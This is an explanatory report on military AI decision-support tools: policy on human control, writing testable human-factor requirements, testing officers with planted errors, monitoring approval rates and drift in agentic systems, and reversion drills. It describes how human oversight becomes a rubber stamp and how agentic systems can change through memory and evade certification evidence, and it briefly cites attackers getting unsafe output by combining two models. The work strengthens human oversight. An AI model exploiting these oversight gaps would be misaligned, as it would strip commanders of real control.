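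The directive covers only weapon systems, so decision-support software such as Maven appears to need no senior review under it, even when it influences hundreds of strikes a day. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would extend senior review to the stages where much of the target selection now happens, but officials would have to review a huge system whose software changes every few weeks.

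President Donald Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026 in memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new text must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline has passed, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. A newer version may exist but be unpublished.

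US targeting doctrine may be changing. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relayed Western press reports that a revised doctrine keeps humans initiating action for now, but foresees systems in which AI initiates it under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state agency with reasons to alarm its readers, so this needs to be confirmed from the doctrine itself. If the reports are accurate, humans would move from approving actions to vetoing those that AI initiates.

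### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement included the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

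The two phrases set different standards. An officer who switches on a weapon in the morning is "involved" in what it hits that afternoon, but has no control over the weapon if the radio link is down. Neither phrase specifies which human must decide or how much that person must know. Judging by the accounts published so far, the Minab strike would satisfy Bessent's wording.

Verification would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a line of software, which either side could change overnight. A narrower promise is easier to interpret, such as the 2024 statement by Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a single decision that very few people can make. For conventional strikes, the two governments could start by telling each other which of their weapons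 may fire without approval and what those weapons do when they lose contact.

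## Writing human-factor requirements

Human-factor requirements are testable statements of what people must be able to do with a system under stated conditions. Procurement documents often contain a version of the phrase "always under human control", such as "the commander stays in control". Engineers cannot build a system from such a phrase and testers cannot check one against it, so someone has to turn it into human-factor requirements before a contractor starts work.

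In slides published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016), British defence officials ask whether particular people, with particular equipment and training, can do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions. A written requirement makes this question specific by naming the user, the task, the conditions, the measure and the threshold.

Suppose a tool drafts movement orders for a division and holds each one for five minutes before sending it to the brigades. The requirement "the commander stays in control" could then become: "A duty operations officer who has passed the tool's training course, eight hours into a night shift and handling normal radio traffic, shall recognise an order that breaks the commander's limits and stop it before any brigade receives it, in at least 19 of 20 trials." The new version names the duty officer instead of the commander,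 who is probably asleep when the order goes out. Anyone writing such a requirement has to find out who exercises control in practice.

This requirement protects the veto in the decision-rights table's row for releasing orders to the brigades. Each requirement should cite its row. If a veto has no requirement, nobody will test whether it works. A requirement that fits no row may describe work that the headquarters has stopped doing.

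Control usually takes several requirements. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on NATO research to describe six dimensions of it, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among all the available courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, either at the time or through limits set beforehand
- time to decide and to intervene
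- an accurate enough understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

The movement-order requirement mainly covers time and the ability to intervene. It leaves out freedom of choice, since an officer who can stop an order but cannot send a different one controls only whether the division moves.

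Boardman and McNeish give sample requirements for all six dimensions, with the thresholds left in square brackets. For instance, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project team has to replace the bracketed text with a number and choose a test. If the team only deletes the brackets, the contract will contain a vague requirement.

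### What the standards require

The main US rule is Instruction 5000.95. It defines human systems integration as both an engineering process and a management task, according to the US Department of War's page *Human Systems Integration*. The work covers seven fields: human factors engineering, manpower (how many people), personnel (what kind of people), training, safety and health, protection and survival, and living conditions. A higher-level directive calls for planning to begin early in a programme. These rules bind the department's officials, who must write the work into contracts to bind a supplier.

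*MIL-STD-46855A* gives officials wording for human-factor requirements. The standard sets out the human engineering that a contractor must do during analysis, design and testing. One aim is to achieve the required human performance in operating, maintaining, controlling and supporting the system. It binds a contractor when a statement of work cites it, and officials can cite all or part of it. Document Center's *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011) lists the May 2011 revision as current, last validated in December 2020, so the text predates ChatGPT by more than a decade. A newer industry standard, SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), covers the wider field and numbers its "shall" statements so that officials can pick the ones that suit a programme.

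Britain's Defence Standard 00-251 also works through contracts. The 2016 edition applied to defence acquisition contracts of any size that had a human element, according to GlobalSpec's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 0* (2016). The buyer and supplier could agree to adapt how the supplier showed compliance. The current edition, UK MOD's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), still frames its requirements as an arrangement between an "Acquirer" and a "Supplier".

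Contracts are better at setting requirements for equipment than for organisations. A supplier can be held responsible for a confusing display, but not for a general who later removes the second image analyst. A headquarters that merges two sections around software it already owns may not sign a contract, so the standard is not triggered. The US instruction includes manpower and training, but it too treats them as part of acquiring a system. Commanders who reorganise a staff therefore have to write requirements for their own headquarters and name someone to enforce them.

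The British directive on AI, JSP 936, comes closer to covering the organisation. UK MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to AI projects throughout the ministry and names software that develops courses of action as within its scope. The US directive on autonomous weapons appears to leave such software out. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, and the difference matters here:

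| Projects must | Projects should |
|---|---|
| Identify the users and write human-factor requirements with acceptance criteria | Say how they will demonstrate that the system meets each requirement |
| Involve users in testing, including after a software update or retraining of the AI | Train users on unusual cases that force them back to manual working |
| Analyse how people and AI divide the work in every mode, and leave no gap in accountability | Plan for changes in staff numbers, skills and organisational structure |
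| Consider whether existing performance targets remain acceptable when AI replaces human decisions | Identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator |

The directive is therefore firmer about which tasks people keep than about how many people the headquarters will need to do them. It also makes an older human-factors process compulsory for military equipment, although UK MOD acknowledges in a footnote that neither this process nor Defence Standard 00-251 specifically addresses AI.

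The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Projects that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The second part, which contains the guidance, was not public when *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, described it. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

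NATO's work on human control is advice. One NATO team developed the six dimensions, and a later research group built on them. NATO's research organisation, the STO, released the later group's final report in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* explains that the group regards human control as part of a complex system of people and technology rather than a simple attribute. On that view, a project needs requirements for crews, procedures and training as well as for software. But there is no agreed figure for a project to copy, and the summary of an STO symposium called for researchers to develop robust ways of measuring human control.

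Human readiness levels are also advisory unless a contract or policy invokes them. The standard that defines them, ANSI/HFES 400, comes from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) uses "human readiness" to mean how ready a technology is for its intended users. The scale has nine levels and is used alongside the scale for technical maturity, because software can run without faults and still be too hard for people to use. Establishing human-centred requirements is part of level 3. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, a system at level 9 has succeeded in operations across its full range of conditions, and someone systematically monitors how people perform with it.

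*Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, 2024) explains that specialists answer a standard set of questions to arrive at a single number. A programme manager can read that number at a glance, which makes human problems harder to ignore in a meeting about cost and schedule. But *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) points out that the standard does not set out how to produce the evidence for a level and relies on an organisation's existing policies. A single number can also hide differences between users. A planning tool might be ready for a division's staff in a building with good power and networks, but far from ready for a battalion's staff in a vehicle. It is safer to give each group of users its own level and to reassess it after a major update.

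### A planning tool in a divisional headquarters

Suppose a division acquires software that drafts courses of action from data on supplies, terrain and the enemy. It produces four plans on an ordinary day and 16 on a busy one. Two officers review each plan before the commander decides, and battalions then receive orders based on the plan. A serious error is one that would make the plan fail or violate the commander's limits, such as sending tanks over a bridge that cannot hold their weight.

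The table gives one requirement for each level of the command chain. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Level | User and task | Conditions | Measure and threshold | Place in the decision map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A planning officer looks for serious errors in a draft plan | Eight hours into a shift, with 20 minutes and correct evidence available outside the tool | Finds at least 80% of planted errors and rejects at most 5% of sound plans | Draft a plan: recommends |
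| Team | A second officer, from another section, checks the same plan | Has 20 minutes, has not seen the first officer's comments, and uses a source independent of the tool | The pair find at least 95% of planted errors and reject at most 10% of sound plans | Draft a plan: can veto |
| Field | A battalion staff replaces the tool's plan by hand | Tool and data network fail without warning, at night, during a move | Issues a workable order within 60 minutes in at least nine of ten trials | Issue battalion orders: decides |
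| Headquarters | Both reviewing officers finish before the commander decides | 16 plans in a day, with the usual number of staff on duty | Each has 20 uninterrupted minutes for at least 95% of plans, and any other plan waits | Choose a plan: decides |
| Strategic | A ministry official with no training on the tool reconstructs a decision | Stored records only | Within 24 hours, identifies the approver, the data and their age, the software version and the discarded options, for every order sampled | Choose a plan: answers for it |

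The individual and team thresholds depend on each other. If one draft plan in 20 contains a serious error, a staff that drafts four plans a day will produce an average of six bad ones in a 30-day month. An officer who finds 80% of the errors will miss an average of 1.2 a month. If a second officer works independently and finds 80% of the errors the first missed, 0.24 a month will remain, or about one every four months. Together the two officers find 96% of the errors, which just meets a team threshold of 95%. If they copy each other, they will still find only 80% and fail to meet it.

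The limits on rejecting sound plans stop an officer from passing the test by rejecting everything. Two reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% will together reject just under 10%, or about 11 of the month's 114 sound plans. Somebody has to redo those plans, so a headquarters with few planners might want a lower limit.

At the 95% threshold, one plan in 400 would reach the commander with a serious error that both reviewers had missed. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the staff performs without the tool. One approach the UK MOD suggests is to show that a new system performs at least as well overall as the one it replaces. The division should therefore plant errors in hand-made plans too, and tighten the threshold if fewer of those errors reach the commander.

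The comparison should include what the staff understand. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich studied how AI might help German fighter pilots manage missions with drones in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (2026). They argue that people must be as capable of acting in a mission planned with AI as in one planned today, which includes knowing its goals, tasks and current state. This is a harder test than comparing the plans on paper, because a staff might produce a better plan with the tool but be less able to change it when the enemy acts unexpectedly.

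The battalion's 60-minute limit comes from a common army planning rule that a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If a battalion usually has three hours' notice, its staff can use one hour. A division that expects less notice needs a shorter limit. The test also needs a written definition of "workable", such as every company having a task, a route and enough fuel. Otherwise a staff could meet the deadline with an order that nobody could carry out.

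The review time follows from the conditions of the first two requirements. Officers who find 80% of errors in 20 minutes may find far fewer in five, so the headquarters has to provide the 20 minutes in war as well. If two officers each review four plans, the work takes two hours and 40 minutes of staff time. Sixteen plans take ten hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one person's 12-hour shift. The division has to add that time to its staffing or limit how many plans the tool may submit. Making unreviewed plans wait ensures that none is approved just because nobody objected. In an emergency the commander can still order an unreviewed plan, but does so knowing that it hasn't been checked.

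Strategic leaders need an answer within a day because they often have to explain an incident in public long before any inquiry ends. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave the public a false account of the airliner's flight, although the ship's tapes held the correct figures. The official in the test should have no training on the tool, since a minister who needs the supplier's engineers to interpret the records also depends on the supplier's account of any fault. The threshold covers every sampled order because software keeps these records, so fatigue can't excuse a missing one.

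### Requirements that miss the point

A contractor can satisfy "a human shall be in the loop" by adding an approval button, and an army can do so by seating someone in front of it. Boardman and McNeish discuss the resulting "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and lack the time, understanding or power to change what the system does. A useful requirement sets a measurable test of whether the person can intervene successfully, as the movement-order example does.

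Operators can also intervene without stopping the system. German air force pilots who reviewed a mock-up of a mission-management screen at a workshop told Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues that they especially wanted an efficient way to give the AI new constraints, such as a no-fly zone or an instruction to keep half the drones within a certain distance of the pilot's own aircraft. A requirement could set how quickly a pilot must be able to enter a no-fly zone and confirm that the revised plan respects it. The workshop collected opinions and did not measure performance, so the time limit would have to come from trials.

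Another mistake is to measure trust when the aim is correct reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude, and people do not always act on it. An officer who doubts the software may accept its plan anyway because there is no time to write another.

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One officer trusts it completely and accepts them all. A more sceptical colleague accepts 80 of the 90 right ones and rejects eight of the ten wrong ones. The first officer will score higher on a trust questionnaire and also makes more correct decisions, 90 against 88, but accepts ten bad recommendations to the colleague's two. Counting correct decisions rewards blind acceptance whenever the tool is usually right. The requirement therefore needs separate thresholds for errors caught and good advice rejected,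 like those for the planning officers. How to balance them depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Rejecting ten good recommendations to stop eight bad ones is worthwhile if the bad ones would kill people, but perhaps not if they would send a truck on a slower road.

Official documents often call for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Pentagon guidebook on testing during development, lists it among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. The UK MOD wants training to help users calibrate their trust for different uses and conditions. Neither aim can be tested until someone defines it as behaviour. Questionnaires can help explain why officers ignore a tool, but a supplier required to reach a trust score can do so by making the software sound more confident.

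Requirements also fail when they leave out the people who will use the system. Johns Hopkins APL (2022), a US research laboratory, describes an Army technology that was not ready for human use. The Army found that its developers had not considered soldiers' mental and physical abilities or finished analysing their tasks. The requirements did not specify that a soldier must be able to carry it.

Training and staffing are the easiest things to leave out of the requirements for the planning tool. If the supplier coaches the test officers for a week and the army later gives new officers an afternoon of training, the test result doesn't apply to the new officers. The requirement should fix the length and content of the course, and the testers should choose officers who have had that course and no other training on the tool. The requirement should also state the number of reviewers on each shift.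 A commander who later cuts one of those posts has to test the headquarters again or accept the risk in writing.

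## Testing people and machine together, before and after fielding

A tool that drafts courses of action for a division, with two officers reviewing each plan, can pass every software test and still harm the division, because the officers may approve bad plans or be unable to manage when the tool stops working. To find these problems, testers have to watch its intended users do realistic work with it, and check again once it is in service.

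### Setting up the test

The test officers should resemble those who will be on duty on an ordinary night. They should have the usual rank and experience, have taken the standard training course, and have had no part in designing the tool. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so it is better to choose officers from the duty roster. In the Air Force's DASH trials, crews worked beside the developers who built their tools. This helps improve the software but is weak evidence of how people who weren't involved in its development will use it.

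The test workload should match a bad day. If the tool will produce 16 plans on a busy day, the officers should face 16 in the test, along with the usual radio calls, a shift change and a superior who wants an immediate answer. A reviewer with one plan and a quiet room will catch errors that the same person would miss when tired and overloaded.

Testers also need a comparison without AI. If crews miss one planted error in ten, the tool may have made them careless, or they may miss that many without it. Ideally, every crew works both with and without the tool, on two scenarios of similar difficulty. Half the crews start with the tool and half without it, so that practice on the first scenario doesn't favour either method. Both methods need equally well-organised data, which the human planners in DASH 3 did not have.

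Scoring the tool's plans before anyone reviews them is also worthwhile, because it shows whether review improves them. Suppose 85% of hand-made plans are sound, compared with 95% of the tool's plans before review and 94% after. Comparing only the reviewed plans with the hand-made ones would make the tool look like a success, but it would not show that officers had spent hours making the tool's plans slightly worse.

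At some point the testers should cut off the tool without warning, while a plan is half finished. If the screen goes blank, the test measures how quickly the crew can finish by hand. If the map stops updating but looks normal, the test also measures how long they take to notice. If a crew that has worked by hand throughout needs 50 more minutes to finish, and a crew that has just lost the tool needs 90, relying on the tool has added 40 minutes to the work after the cutoff.

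Each run should record the outcome, the officers' situation awareness, their workload and their reliance on the tool. Umpires who do not know which crews had the tool should judge whether each plan would have worked. The freeze test measures situation awareness, the workload measures show how hard the officers are working, and separate counts of errors caught and good advice rejected show how they rely on the tool. These results should be read together, because officers who produce good plans but cannot say where the enemy is will probably struggle when the tool stops. Good plans from exhausted officers suggest that they are catching errors through an effort they could not keep up for a month.

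### Choosing the errors to plant

Planted errors should be ones the tool could plausibly make. Larwood and colleagues offer a way to list such errors before the software is finished. They mark each point where the machine passes something to a person, or a person to the machine, and ask a standard set of questions about it. The table applies these questions to the planning tool.

| Question about the tool's output | An error to plant |
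|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is it acceptable? | A route over a bridge too weak for tanks |
| Bias: do the mistakes follow a pattern? | Fuel estimates that are always too low for one brigade |
| Variability: does the same input give the same result? | Two different plans from the same data, an hour apart |
| Stability: does a small change in input have a large effect? | An attack that moves to another valley because one truck broke down |
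| Uncertainty: does it show how sure it is? | A six-hour-old enemy position marked as current |
| Robustness: does it cope at the edge of its intended conditions? | Driving times for dry roads after a snowfall |

A list like this covers only the failures that somebody thinks of, so testers should add real errors from earlier trials. They should also include omissions, such as an enemy battery that the tool leaves off the map.

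A few experienced planners should try to find the errors beforehand, with the same evidence and time limit as the test officers. If none of them finds a particular error, the testers should leave it out of the score and report it as one that human review will not stop.

The testers should plant errors rarely, in perhaps one plan in 20, without saying when. Officers will probably guess that an exercise includes some, so they will still score somewhat better than they would in service. Each faulty plan also needs a hidden tag and must be blocked from sending, so that it can't reach a real unit.

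### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which examines how well they work in realistic conditions. It requires testers to evaluate the people along with the software. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Planted errors measure this ability to recognise and react. The test also covers the instructions that users receive.

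Testers must keep a set of data hidden from the developers. It makes sense to hide planted errors too, because a supplier who knew them could coach the officers to spot them.

The manual sets no pass marks, and some of its terms need careful reading. It defines "workload" as how much work the system can handle, not the user's mental effort. But it also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, so a test plan should specify which kind of workload it covers. The manual also asks testers to evaluate "confidence" between user and system, a measure with the same weakness as a trust score unless testers check what users do.

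The manual's largest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test methods mature. Until then, the rules that would best fit a planning tool built on a language model do not cover it. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more recent guidance on testing during development, but it is not binding. Programmes can still choose to apply the manual's human tests to a language model.

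### How many errors are enough

If officers are required to catch at least 90% of planted errors, a test with only ten errors is too small to show reliably whether they do. Officers who catch only 80% in the long run would still have a 38% chance of catching at least nine and passing.

A common standard is 95% confidence, which here means that officers whose true rate is only 90% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. A pass is then good evidence that they do better. If officers have a 90% chance of catching each error, their chance of catching two in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For 28 in a row it is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. The smallest test that meets the standard therefore has 29 errors, and officers must catch all of them to pass.

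With one miss allowed, the test needs 46 errors:

0.9⁴⁶ + (46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵) = 0.048, or 4.8%

The part before the plus sign is the chance of catching all 46. The rest is the chance of missing exactly one, which could be any of the 46.

A longer test is fairer to good officers. The table shows how likely officers of different ability are to pass.

| Errors planted | Misses allowed | Officers who catch 90% | Officers who catch 95% | Officers who catch 99% |
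|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

With 29 errors, even officers who catch 99% fail a quarter of the time. Testers have to choose a row before they start, because if they plant 29 errors, see one miss and then carry on to 46, officers who catch only 90% have a 7.2% chance of passing.

The same arithmetic shows that a short test proves little. An officer who stops 19 of 20 bad movement orders has met the requirement as written, but the result shows with 95% confidence only that the officer's true rate of stopping such orders is above 78%.

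Spacecraft engineers use the same numbers. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that NASA wants inspectors to find 90% of cracks of a given size in critical metal parts, with 95% confidence. One approved method needs at least 29 flawed specimens. It also needs sound ones, because otherwise an inspector could pass by calling every part cracked.

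The NASA result applies only to the crack size tested. Similarly, officers who catch 29 impossible bridges have not shown that they would notice a slightly low fuel estimate. If subtle errors matter, they need a separate set of 29 test cases. Variety within each set also matters. AFGROW, an engineering website on cracks in aircraft structures, recommends testing with as many cracked sites as is practical, partly because a larger set covers more of the types that inspectors will meet.

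### Why one crew proves less

The calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent trial. Twenty-nine errors given to one crew are not independent, because the same people bring the same habits to every plan, and after they find one weak bridge they check all the bridges.

Suppose that half of an army's crews catch every error and the other half catch 80%, so the average is 90%. If testers give all 29 errors to one randomly chosen crew, a strong crew always passes and a weak one almost never does, so the tool has about a 50% chance of passing. If they instead give one error to each of 29 randomly chosen crews, the chance is 4.7%, as intended.

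Few armies can spare 29 crews for a test. With six, testers can give each crew several planted errors, use more errors overall, and publish each crew's score separately. They should also claim less, because one crew's perfect score, though good evidence about that crew, is weak evidence about the rest of the army.

Testing a requirement on individual officers takes a manageable amount of work. If one plan in 20 contains an error, a test needs 580 plans to include 29 errors. Split among 29 officers, that is 20 plans each, which takes six hours and 40 minutes at 20 minutes a plan. Their reviews of the 551 sound plans also show how often officers reject good work.

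### Systems that change while in use

All this assumes that the division will use the same tool that was tested. Agentic systems, which are built from AI agents, make that doubtful. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They found that these practices rely on eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken.

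| What established tests assume | How an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | Moving a repair unit and removing the unit that screens the main attack are both "reassignments" |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The system chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | New tools and agents can join after certification |
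| Repeated trials are independent | Each step shapes the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | The system reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents can produce sound partial plans that contradict each other |
| A person can supervise the system | Its opacity, changes and speed leave the operator less understanding and less time |

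Richard and colleagues divide the case for fielding a system into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, and they think the argument fails. A test may accurately show what the system did last month, but if the system has since built up memory and gained tools, the result no longer supports a claim about what it will do today. They think narrower claims can still be made, such as that an agent works in one defined role or that separate software blocks certain actions before they take effect.

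Their conclusions come mostly from reasoning about how such systems work, and they tested none. They also read only public documents, so they may have missed answers from classified programmes. They do cite some evidence for the point about parts and wholes. In a 2024 experiment, attackers obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone.

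Richard and colleagues list human supervision among the eight weakened assumptions, but they do not assess whether current methods could restore confidence in it. They give two reasons. First, supervision depends on both the operator and the system, and measuring it takes experiments on people, which their collection of practices leaves out. Second, it depends on how stable the system is, since nobody can judge whether an officer relies on a tool the right amount without knowing how well the tool performs. They call supervision the largest remaining gap and warn that until someone fills it, promises of human oversight rest on "the presence of an operator".

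Planted errors can fill part of that gap. Because testers write the errors themselves, they can measure whether officers catch a given mistake even if the system behaves differently every week. These tests cannot show how often the system will make that mistake in service or whether it will make new ones, so monitoring is still needed after the army issues the system.

### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

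One of the review's fictional examples shows what monitoring should look for. A system tracks every unit in a theatre and proposes new tasks as units finish work, take losses or arrive. Officers approve each proposal. The number they must review depends on how fast the system produces proposals, so they have the least time for each when fighting is heaviest. Approvals rise both as the system improves and as approving becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues argue that once officers approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They want headquarters to count rejections and record the reasons.

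Acceptance and override rates are a start, but by themselves they don't show good judgement. Suppose two officers each review 200 proposals, ten of which are wrong. One officer rejects the ten wrong proposals, while the other rejects ten good ones and approves all ten wrong ones. Both have a 95% acceptance rate and a 5% override rate.

To tell them apart, somebody has to find out which proposals were right. A headquarters can have an experienced officer re-examine a random sample of past proposals without seeing the original decisions. If the sample contains 59 approved proposals and all are sound, the headquarters can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its approvals are wrong. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes a sample of 299 with none wrong. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, and should also check rejected proposals to see how much good advice the staff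 throws away.

The rates are still useful as a warning. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. If acceptance jumps from 90% to 99% in a month without a software update, or one officer accepts every proposal that colleagues question, a supervisor should look at the cases. A target for overrides would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by rejecting proposals at random.

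Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient and propose compulsory review points and decision logs that others can audit. Their proposal is an opinion unsupported by trial data, and officers can come to approve out of habit even when review is compulsory. If they must give a reason for each rejection, they may also find it easier to approve. Accepting a short spoken note as the reason, or also requiring a brief explanation for a random sample of approvals, would even out the effort.

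### Retesting and expiry dates

The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new testing after fielding, and test strategies must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its surroundings. Clear triggers include a new model, a new source of data, a move to another climate, a shorter training course and a cut in the number of reviewers. Software staff may not think of changes to training or reviewer numbers as changes to the system.

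Small updates do not need the full test. The headquarters can rerun a stored set of old problems, compare the results, and give a few officers a new set of planted errors. The corps that developed Maven worked in 90-day cycles, so a four-month test of each version would finish after the corps had replaced that version.

An agent with memory can change its behaviour without any update. One remedy Richard and colleagues discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was at certification and regularly feed it a sample of the live data the working system receives. If the two start to disagree, the working system's accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour. Testers first have to run the frozen copy many times on one problem to see how much its answers vary anyway. The comparison shows only that the system has changed, so a person has to judge whether it has learned something useful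 or got worse.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. A useful report gives the software version, what the screen showed, what the officer did and what turned out to be true. It should cover near misses, such as a bad order that someone stopped at the last moment. A low number of reports may mean that there are few problems or that officers fear blame, so the total proves little. Testers can plant each real error in the next test. Instructors should also be told about it so that they can teach crews, since Patriot crews did not learn about such errors before 2003.

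Evidence should also have an expiry date and an owner. Richard and colleagues recommend both for risks that testing cannot settle, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For the planning tool, a record might look like this, with illustrative dates:

| Evidence | Expires after | Expires at once if | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers catch at least 90% of planted errors | Six months | The model changes, or the staff loses a reviewer | Chief of plans |
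| Fuel estimates are accurate | Three months | The division gets new vehicles or moves to a new climate | Chief logistics officer |
| Battalions can replace a plan by hand within an hour | Three months | Half the battalion's staff have changed | Battalion commander |

An expiry date only matters if something happens when it passes. For example, the tool might lose permission to draft combat plans and go back to planning supply runs until the staff has retested it. Otherwise, a busy headquarters will let the date pass without retesting.

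### Reversion drills

Reversion means returning to human or manual working when the AI fails, loses its connection or can no longer be trusted. Testing it once before fielding is not enough, because staff change and the manual tools fall out of date. Drills should be unannounced, take place on a busy shift, and last long enough for a backlog to build up. Staff may simply postpone work during an hour without the tool, so a day-long drill is needed to show whether they can command without it.

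The drill should include the decision to switch the tool off. Staff don't face that decision when the screen goes dead, but they do when the tool starts giving slightly odd answers. Somebody on each shift needs the authority to stop using it, and the exercise should test whether a captain at night would dare to do so. Observers can gradually worsen the tool's output and record when someone acts.

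Working manually is one of several fallbacks. The Department of Defense wants test organisations to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version of the system or a safer mode. An earlier version is quick to restore, but it may not read the newest data and officers may have forgotten its faults, so returning to it needs a separate drill.

Going back to the tool also takes practice. During the outage, the staff will have moved units and used fuel without the software recording it. If officers switch it on again without entering those changes, its next plan will start from the wrong positions and fuel levels. A drill should therefore end only when the tool's data match the staff's records and a named officer has confirmed the match.

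### Whether testing takes too long

Commanders can fairly object that all this testing slows fielding. An enemy won't wait for it to finish, and troops without the new tool have to keep using a worse one. The delay may lead to deaths this month, even if the testing protects troops from a faulty plan next year.

Testing need not cause a long delay. The 29 officers need one working day with the tool and another without it. Writing the scenarios and finding the officers takes longer, but a headquarters can do both while developers finish the software. An army that skips tests can also lose the use of what it has fielded, as the US Army did when the Air Force took away its Patriot batteries' authority to fire.

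Fielding in stages shortens the wait further. Kapusta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for the assurance of AI-enabled systems*, offer the Pentagon a process meant to get useful AI into service swiftly without overlooking critical risks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise calls for repeated evaluation as a system's capabilities grow. For the planning tool, the stages could be:

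- The tool drafts plans that nobody uses, and testers compare them with the staff's own.
- One division uses it for supply runs behind the front, and officers review every plan.
- After the planted-error test and a reversion drill, the same division uses it for combat plans.
- Other divisions adopt it, each with a shorter test of its own staff.

Troops get some benefit at the second stage, months before anyone could finish testing the tool for combat. The first stage is cheap and safe, but it tests only the software, because people don't rely on the tool's plans when they know they won't use them. Good results at that stage therefore don't justify skipping the tests of people.

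Once a tool has advanced a stage, it may be hard to move it back. A division that has used the tool for six months may have given up the planners it would need to work without it, and its commander will be reluctant to report a failed test. Someone outside the division should therefore have the authority to move the tool back a stage, and the division should keep its manual planners until the tool has passed the combat stage. If a war forces an army to skip a stage, the waiver should state who accepted the risk and set a deadline for the missing test.

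## Managing the organisational change

A planning tool can pass every test and still change very little, because headquarters staff keep holding the same meetings and asking for the same slides. Change management is the work of getting an organisation from a tested tool to a new way of working. Most of its theory comes from psychology and business schools, and armies have applied it with mixed results.

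### Lewin's forces and Kotter's steps

The psychologist Kurt Lewin described an organisation as staying the same while the driving forces that push it to change balance the restraining forces that hold it back. His force-field analysis lists both. For a division adopting a planning tool, the driving forces might be an order from above and a shortage of planners. The restraining forces might be a slow network and officers who expect to lose their posts. The commander can push harder or remove an obstacle, and the list helps to identify obstacles, such as the slow network, that repeating the order would not fix.

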